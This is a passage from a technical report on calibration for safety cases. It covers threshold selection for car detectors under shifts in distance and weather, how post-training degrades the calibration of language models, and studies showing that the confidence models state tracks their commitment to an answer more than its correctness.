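where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent trials with error rate α, and h(v, w) = v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − w)) measures how far the observed average lies below the limit. A candidate passes if p is at most 0.05. With 400 frames and a limit of 10%, an observed average of 6% passes, with p below 0.02. An average of 8% is also under the limit but fails, with p at about 0.3, because chance could easily explain it.

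She works through the list towards more lenient thresholds, stops at the first failure and keeps the last candidate that passed. Because she tests them in this order, she can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many candidates there are. The conformal method that Taylor and colleagues used keeps the expected loss within the limit on average over possible sets of labelled images. Learn then Test instead limits the chance that the particular threshold she chose is bad.

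*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this kind of control as holding regardless of how good the model is or how the data are distributed. The engineer doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution. But new frames must still come from the same distribution as the frames she used, with the same mix of distances, weather and places, so the guarantee doesn't cover a shift to rainier weather.

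Under this definition, a frame with no accepted detections contributes zero wrong ones, so a threshold that rejects nearly everything will meet any limit. Patel and Jung therefore report retention, the share of correct detections that the threshold lets through, along with every pass.

### Moving the threshold

They tested three changes of condition, each in both directions. The first was between near and far cars, split at the median distance, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. The second was between clear weather and rain in daytime nuScenes scenes, counting a scene as rainy if its written description contained the word "rain". For the third, they swapped thresholds between the KITTI and nuScenes detectors. This swap changes the sensor, the location and the trained networks together, so it can't isolate any one cause, but it serves as a comparison for the other two.

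After a threshold is moved to a new condition, labelled frames from that condition are used to compute a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion. If the whole interval is at or below the limit, the target is "applicable" in the new condition. If the whole interval is above the limit, it is "not applicable". Otherwise the result is "not determined". With a limit of 10%, for example, an interval from 4% to 9% would be "applicable", 12% to 20% "not applicable", and 7% to 13% "not determined". Sometimes no candidate threshold passes even in the original condition, so there is none to move.

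Patel and Jung fixed their target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before computing any results, along with looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. No threshold could pass at 0.1% or 0.01%. They tested the other three limits on eight transfers: near to far and far to near on each dataset, clear to rain and back, and the swap in both directions. With two indicators and five random divisions of the frames, this produced 240 outcomes. The test gave a definite result in 168 of them when it treated every frame as independent.

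At the 1% limit, only the spatial threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five divisions. One distance transfer failed on one division and another on three, and no weather transfer failed. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for one or both indicators, while those moved from far to near or from rain to clear weather always passed.

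The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The main cause was the limit itself rather than the transfer, since thresholds that Patel and Jung chose and tested in the same conditions kept a median of at most 33%. Every existence threshold at 1% was below 0.25, so a detection had to come from all four networks to be accepted. On nuScenes, only 39.8% of the labelled cars had a correct detection before any were rejected, so if a threshold keeps 29% of those detections, only about 12% of the cars reach the motion planner. The spatial threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes kept almost no correct detections, and the system met the limit by reporting hardly any cars.

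### Why a threshold stops working

Suppose a system produces 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, and a threshold accepts 80% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. The threshold accepts 720 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, so 5.3% of the accepted outputs are wrong. In harder conditions, the system might produce 500 correct outputs and 500 wrong ones, with the scores within each group distributed as before. The same threshold then accepts 400 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, so 33.3% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

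The system ranks its outputs equally well in both cases, so AUROC is the same. AUROC compares correct and wrong outputs in pairs, one of each, and therefore doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

Patel and Jung identify four changes that can push a transferred threshold over its limit. One is an increase in wrong detections. Another is a shift in the indicator's values. The median spatial indicator for correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a cut-off of 0.2 would accept fewer than half of the correct detections on nuScenes and more than half on KITTI. If the values of correct and wrong detections shift together and keep their order, AUROC stays the same. Wrong detections can also bunch up in frames where little else is accepted, which raises the average over frames without changing the overall total. Finally, the values of correct and wrong detections can overlap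 more than before. This lowers AUROC, which can't reflect the other three changes.

All four were among the failures in the study. In each pair of figures below, the first comes from the condition where Patel and Jung chose the threshold, and the second from the condition where they used it.

| Transfer and indicator | AUROC | Wrong share of all detections | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% | None reported |
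| Near to far, nuScenes, spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% | None reported |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% | Different spread over frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% | Shifted values |

AUROC improves greatly in the last row, but the threshold failed at every limit tested. It accepted 8% of the wrong detections on nuScenes and about 25% on KITTI, because the same threshold value was much higher on KITTI's scale.

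A threshold chosen at the 10% limit had a false acceptance proportion of 0.09 in clear weather and 0.17 in rain. It accepted nearly the same shares of correct and of wrong detections in both conditions, so the arithmetic of the 1,000 outputs should apply. In clear weather, 33% of all detections and 12% of accepted detections were wrong. Raising only the 33% to 42% makes 17% of accepted detections wrong, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The average over frames rose more, from 9% to the same 17%, so the way wrong detections were spread over frames also contributed to the increase.

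A reviewer who compared only the two AUROC figures would have concluded that rain did no harm. The figures don't establish that rain helped, either, because they come from one split of the data and have no confidence intervals, and all of the rain frames come from 24 recorded scenes. The label "rain" covers both falling rain and wet roads, and the rainy scenes differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so busier streets may have caused some of the increase in wrong detections.

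The definition of "wrong" affects the distance results in a similar way. A box counts as correct only if its 3D overlap with the labelled box is at least 0.5. Some boxes on distant cars that fail this test might pass under nuScenes' own rule, which compares box centres. Some "wrong" detections on KITTI may also be real cars that nobody labelled.

The right repair depends on why the threshold failed. If only the values have shifted, a new threshold chosen in the new condition can restore the old performance. If there are more wrong detections, or the values separate correct from wrong less well, the engineer has to accept a larger share of errors among the accepted outputs or reject more correct ones. In the example with 500 correct and 500 wrong outputs, getting the share of errors back to 5.3% would take a threshold that accepts wrong outputs at one-eighteenth of the rate for correct ones,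 compared with half the rate originally. A threshold that strict will usually reject many more correct outputs.

### How many error-free recordings a pass requires

The minimum amount of data for a pass follows from the most favourable case, in which the test turns up no errors at all. Suppose the true error rate is exactly at the limit α and each of n independent units either contains an error or doesn't. The chance that all n are free of errors is (1 − α)ⁿ. For an error-free test to count as evidence that the rate is below α, this chance has to be no larger than the error probability δ that the engineer allows:

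$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The inequality changes direction in the second step because ln(1 − α) is negative. Patel and Jung allow 5% for choosing a threshold and 2.5% for wrongly declaring that it passes, because the 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond each end.

| Limit on wrong detections | Units to choose a threshold (δ = 5%) | Units to test it (δ = 2.5%) |
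|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as much data, but halving δ from 5% to 2.5% adds less than a quarter. At δ = 5% the minimum is roughly 3/α, which is where the earlier figure of about 300 failure-free coding jobs comes from. Any error raises the requirement. With pass-or-fail units and a limit of 1%, a single error raises the minimum from 299 units to 473. Showing that a system exceeds its limit can take far less data, because a few units full of errors may be enough.

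Whether the datasets are large enough depends on whether you count frames or scenes. In one of the divisions, nuScenes supplied 392 rain frames for choosing a threshold and 414 for testing it, which is enough frames at 1%. But the labelled frames are half a second apart and come from scenes about 20 seconds long. If the detector mistakes a roadside container for a car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so the forty or so frames in that scene are closer to one observation than to forty. When Patel and Jung divided frames at random, near-copies also ended up in both the selection data and the test data. ISO/PAS 8800 lists near-copies split between training and test data as a lack of independence.

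They therefore repeated the analysis treating each recorded sequence as one unit, a step added after the original plan was fixed. The definite answers fell from 168 of 240 to 5, all of them passes on nuScenes at the loose 10% limit. Choosing a threshold at the 1% limit takes 299 scenes, and nuScenes validation has only 150. KITTI had 20 to 22 drives for selection, too few even for the 10% limit, and the rain data had 9 to 12 scenes in each part.

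Counting by sequence removes the failures as well as most of the passes, so the data don't show whether the threshold stays within its limit in rain. Patel and Jung did another run in which they kept whole sequences together when splitting the data but still counted frames. The transfers that had consistently failed before failed again. Near-identical frames on both sides of the split therefore don't explain the failures, although the evidence for the failures is still weaker than the frame counts suggest.

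Counting by sequence may understate the amount of independent data, because it ignores the variation within each scene. It may also overstate it, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive and share the vehicle, the day and the weather. The 368 rain scenes needed for a test at 1% would fill only about two hours of driving, but they would not be independent if they all came from a single downpour. The engineer would need many separate drives on different days and in different places.

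She could avoid some of that work by testing on a mixture of weather, but the result would depend on the mixture. If the proportion is 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, a set of recordings that is 10% rain averages 9.8% and meets a limit of 10%. At 15% rain, the average is 10.2% and the same detector fails. A detector that meets the limit separately in each kind of weather also meets it in any mixture, as long as each kind of weather on the road resembles the recordings. Patel and Jung note that recording a rare condition more often than it occurs changes the average over all frames, but provides the units needed to test that condition separately.

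An engineer whose threshold fails in rain can choose another one for rain, but errors in the car's rain signal then use up part of the allowance for wrong detections. Distance is easier because each detection includes it. She can also look for one threshold that passes in every condition. A common threshold for near and far cars never failed the test, though it kept fewer correct detections nearby. Either way, Patel and Jung would have her set a second limit, on missed cars, and test it in the same conditions. If the result is "not determined", they advise treating rain as unverified until there are more recordings. If the threshold fails, the manufacturer can also restrict where and when the car may drive itself.

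## Token probabilities before and after post-training

Rain and distance affect a detector after training, but a language model's confidence scores can lose their calibration during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

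OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that this second stage harms calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter (A, B, C and D), grouped the options by probability, and plotted the share of each group that was correct. Before post-training, the probabilities generally matched those shares, with an ECE of 0.007. Afterwards, they matched much less closely, and the ECE was 0.074.

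On multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average, so post-training had not made the model worse at answering.

Calibration also differed a lot between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

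Multiple-choice tests are convenient because the whole answer is a single token, the letter. On an open question, the model splits its probability among the many ways to phrase the same answer.

### Adding up the ways to say the same thing

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper from Apple, deal with this by grouping answers that mean the same. The confidence in a meaning k, given a question x, is the total probability of all the texts z that express it:

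$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here B is the rule that assigns each text to a meaning. Suppose a model gives "1879" a probability of 0.3, "In 1879" 0.2 and "It collapsed in December 1879" 0.1. B assigns all three texts to the same meaning, so the model's confidence in 1879 is 0.6, even though no single text has a probability above 0.3.

Nobody can list every possible text, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. They prompt the model with five example questions and answers, followed by the real question, and generate 50 answers. They then reduce each answer to a short form, such as a number or a name. For trivia questions, another language model judges which short forms mean the same. They take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the sampled confidence. If the true share is 0.6, the estimate will typically fall between 0.53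 and 0.67.

The experiments covered base models and post-trained ("instruct") models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). The two model types and three answer styles make six configurations. The questions came from two mathematics collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Only the mathematics experiments used chain-of-thought.

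Of the six configurations tested across more than 650 evaluations, only base models answering briefly and base models answering in a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The table gives the errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Qwen3 model | Base, brief | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruct, brief | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, reasoning |
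|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model is nearly always certain and nearly always wrong. That is odd for models that can do mathematics, and the method used to extract brief answers may explain part of it. Other model families had less extreme errors. On the same questions, the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3 had errors of at most 0.22 in every configuration.

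Reasoning made the base models in the table much worse calibrated, but the instruct models, which are the ones people would use as assistants, had their lowest calibration errors when they reasoned.

The base models that reasoned were also underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different mistakes, the confidence is 0.6. If this happens on question after question, 0.6 is far too low for the most common answer. It would be about right for an operator who generates a single answer, which has a 60% chance of being correct.

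Nakkiran and colleagues found no advantage for larger models. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The 2023 medical paper had suggested that calibration might improve with scale, and several studies of multiple-choice questions did find this in base models.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

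Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to report their confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from the pretraining loss. When a question x is followed in the training data by the text y, the loss is −ln p(y | x), which is high when the model gives y a low probability.

Suppose that on all questions where a model has a confidence of 0.7 in its top answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Someone could multiply the probability of every text expressing the top answer by 0.643 and then rescale the probabilities of all texts, including those, so that the total is 1 again. The confidence becomes 0.6, and the average loss on those questions falls by

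$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

If the answer had been right 80% of the time, raising its probability would have lowered the loss instead. An adjustment of this kind can lower the loss unless confidence already equals accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers, the model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment can lower its expected loss on those questions. They also prove that if such adjustments can lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error is small. The theorem does not establish that any real model meets either condition.

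The result requires assuming that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This assumption is fairly modest, since training doesn't have to find the best possible model. Błasiok and colleagues earlier proved a related but weaker result about neural networks.

The remaining problem is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make "1879" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the very first token, before it has settled on a phrasing. Let g be the chance that the answer will end up in the top group if the model writes a particular token next. The adjusted probability of that token is

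$$\tilde{p}(\text{token}) \;\propto\; p(\text{token})\,\bigl(1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}\bigr),$$

where e^τ is the factor for the whole group, 0.643 in the example. A token that always leads to the top answer has its weight multiplied by 0.643, and one that never leads there keeps its weight. Given the values of g, the calculation is easy, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do it. That shows how simply a network could represent the correction, but not that training will find it.

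If these three steps hold, a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the right answer. Only one of the steps has been proved, and the other two have partial arguments, so the full account of how pretraining leads to calibration is a conjecture.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on base versions of Qwen2.5 in five sizes. For each model and each of the three answer styles, they trained a small set of extra weights to predict the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions from the question alone. Where the extra weights learned the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. Calibration was worse for chain-of-thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences, where the weights learned the distribution poorly. The result supports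 the explanation but does not settle it, because it rests on 15 points from one model family and one set of questions.

The same reasoning helps explain why image classifiers often need recalibration. Guo and colleagues found that a late phase of training made their classifier more accurate but its probabilities worse. Developers of classifiers often accept that because they care about the error rate, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

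### Rewards and reasoning

Reinforcement learning replaces the pretraining loss with a reward, which removes the link to calibration. For example, a model might answer 1879 with probability 0.6 and 1878 with probability 0.4, with those probabilities matching each answer's chance of being right across many similar questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the likelier answer would earn 0.6, so the reward favours a model that gives that answer with probability 1 but is right only 60% of the time.

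How far a real model moves in that direction depends on its training. The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but Nakkiran and colleagues say it doesn't rule calibration out.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage to see which part of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. The second had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers using the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation well, but it is only one lineage, and the researchers have worded their claim in different ways.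 In the paper's November 2025 abstract, they blame reinforcement learning. In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which would include the supervised step that did comparatively little harm here.

A different part of the explanation fails for chain-of-thought. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the first token, so it lacks the values of g that the correction needs. The extra steps help because they let the model reach answers it couldn't have produced immediately. A developer may well accept worse calibration to get those answers, but would then have to measure the reasoning model's confidence separately.

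### Questions unlike the training text

Strictly, the argument applies only to the distribution of text a model was trained on. No model is pretrained on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues suppose a large and varied training set makes a base model behave as if it had been trained on each of their test collections. They expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If many people repeat a false belief in the training text, a model lowers its loss by giving that belief a high probability.

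Facts that change cause a similar problem. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, when Boris Johnson was the British prime minister. A model trained on that text could lower its loss by confidently answering with his name, and nothing in the loss would make it less confident a year later, after he had left office. A detector whose threshold was set on clear days has the same problem in other weather.

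Calibration on rare topics is less certain. A model can be calibrated on average while being overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, much as an object detector can meet a calibration limit on a mix of clear and rainy recordings but exceed it on the rainy ones. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be calibrated on each kind of question separately if it can tell them apart, but they also assume that each kind makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. If such questions hardly ever occur, an adjustment that lowers the loss by 0.023 per question barely changes the overall loss, so training does little to produce it. Questions about an unusual chemical process or a new type of cyberattack may be this rare even though they matter a great deal in a safety case.

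The test with extra weights would not give a warning, because it checks whether a model can predict its own answers. A model could predict perfectly that it will say "Boris Johnson" even if that answer is wrong. The test is easy to run on new questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### Newer models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the multiple-choice comparison on six pairs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markup that divides a conversation into user messages and assistant replies. The first three numeric columns show ECE on MMLU.

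| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% | 74% |

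Post-training raised the ECE of every model, by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added a further 0.03. Accuracy rose too. The smaller Gemma model is close to the worst possible case. A model that was right 58% of the time and always completely certain would have an ECE of 0.42. (The paper describes scoring all four options of each question, but such a model would then get only 0.21, so the figures appear to cover the chosen answer alone.)

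Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read off the probability of the token "true". Post-training made these probabilities less well calibrated for all six models too. For the smaller Gemma model, ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.65 in the chat format. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated and that post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. In *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) found that current models are also systematically overconfident on a measure built on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

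Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial counterexample in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. The paper is mainly about a way of rewarding calibration during training, but for comparison they also trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with a plain reward for correct answers, using 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a factual question set. They measured sampled confidence on HotpotQA and three other sets. Average ECE hardly changed, going from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen, and 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral.

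This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. The paper calls the starting models "Base", but the Llama runs appear to have started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained and may have lost its calibration then. Llama's calibration also changed in different directions on different datasets, which the averages don't show. On HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257 and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81. ECE rose on the other three datasets. On NQ-Open, a collection of open-domain questions, it rose from 0.119 to 0.169 and AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. A developer who tested calibration only on questions like those used in reinforcement learning would have concluded that the training had improved it.

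The models in these comparisons are mostly small by current standards, and their weights are public. Anyone who runs such a model can read its token probabilities, and a developer can read them for its own models, including unreleased base versions. Outsiders who test a commercial model see only the probabilities the provider returns, if any. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) treats token probabilities as "not directly accessible in deployment" and measures stated confidence instead. Some deployments do give access to them. Where they don't, sampling can be a substitute, but it can take a lot of computation. Nakkiran and colleagues generated 50 answers to every question.

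## Percentages that models state about their answers

When a provider returns no token probabilities, the simplest substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Someone then has to test whether those percentages match how often the model is right.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses and to reporting the results. On most of the tests, each model reasoned briefly, then gave an answer and the probability that it was right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right.

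That average combines tests where the models were far too confident with tests where they weren't confident enough. The table below averages the published figures over all 11 models.

| Test | Stated confidence | Correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading passages | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
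| Rating supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 |

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is statistical. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only to the extent that the person or model detects it. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

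On the LSAT puzzles, the average hides two groups of models. Four models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Llama 3.1 (70B) stated 90% confidence on average and was right 38% of the time, while o3 stated 82% and was right 97% of the time. Someone who put the same puzzle to both and trusted the higher percentage would usually have picked the wrong model. (Only 86 of the 230 puzzles counted, because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a readable format.)

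Reading passages and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test, LifeEval, that changes difficulty and little else. A question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability. For a guess k, a radius r, a sex s and a starting age a, it is

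$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr).$$

Here q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and S_i is the chance that someone who has reached age a lives to age i. The tester can therefore compare each stated percentage with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong answer.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and the real probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

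Models differed a lot in how well they adjusted their stated confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty. A slope near 1 means that stated confidence hardly responds to difficulty, and a slope near 0 means that it responds about as much as it should. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six chat models.

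Some reasoning models may have recalled values from public life tables. A language model judge found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave almost no such answers and still reached a slope of 0.18.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reported a similar result before Michael and colleagues described the hard-easy effect in AI as a new finding. It tested three models and found that their confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. When the researchers told a model to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a given race, gender or age, its stated confidence followed stereotypes while its accuracy stayed the same.

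Models may also judge difficulty only coarsely. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. A red herring in the question did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The newest models in the LifeEval study came out in the first half of 2025. For later ones, the most convenient source is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that a quick internet search won't answer. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, asks each model for its confidence and reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

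$$\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Like ECE, it uses bins, but it squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight, so for the same bins it is never smaller than ECE. The figures below, dated 18 February 2026, are from Scale AI, as reported in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, the error a model would have if it stated 100% every time.

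| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

The errors get smaller towards the top of the table, but much of that comes from higher accuracy. A model that states 100% confidence on every question lowers its calibration error just by getting more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate of the six, yet its error is only 4 points below what it would be if the model stated 100% every time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap is 20 points. Average overconfidence can't exceed the RMS error, so Opus must have stated about 80% or less on average, which is still far too high for a model that was right a third of the time.

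Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of these errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question scores worse on both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy has also risen since February. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own evaluations, lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. If calibration errors have fallen since then, higher accuracy alone will account for some of the fall.

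### Confidence or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence behaves like an estimate of correctness. The two-stage experiment, from Google DeepMind, uses a design from studies of rats and monkeys.

In the first stage, the model answers a question and rates its confidence, either on a ten-step scale of labels or from 0 to 100. The prompt doesn't mention a later decision. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and must either commit, which supposedly sends the answer to a user, or abstain, which sends "I don't know" instead.

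Kumaran then measured how well each first-stage rating predicted two things: whether the answer was correct and whether the model later abstained. The difference between them is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the rating predicts the model's later choice better than it predicts the truth. The table covers four models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3), each answering two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

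| Score | AUROC for correctness, range | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

The stated scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one question set, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers, and Kumaran left that combination of model and question set out of the median for numerical ratings.

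A positive gap could also arise if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever it fell below 70%. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from each label rating the part that could be predicted from token probability, the best available measure of the evidence for the answer. If the rest were noise, it should predict neither outcome. It predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but correctness no better than chance (0.49). In the opposite test, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't account for still predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

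Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before it saw the second-stage prompt. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activity in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

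The gap also appeared in reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. Comparing stated confidence with token probability is less useful for these models, because after a long chain of reasoning the probability of the final answer token reflects only a small part of the model's uncertainty. Stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both measures. A user of a reasoning model may have nothing better than the stated percentage, even if it reflects the model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness.

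A model's willingness to commit to an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points for the models that didn't reason. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier study of abstention, also found that stated confidence helped predict when four models would decline to answer, but it was worse than recalibrated token probability at identifying correct answers.

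A safety case could count the same evidence twice. Suppose an operator accepts an answer only if the model states at least 90% confidence and then confirms that the answer should be sent. On Kumaran's evidence, the two checks draw heavily on the same internal state, so passing the second adds much less assurance than a separate safeguard would.

### Whose answer it is

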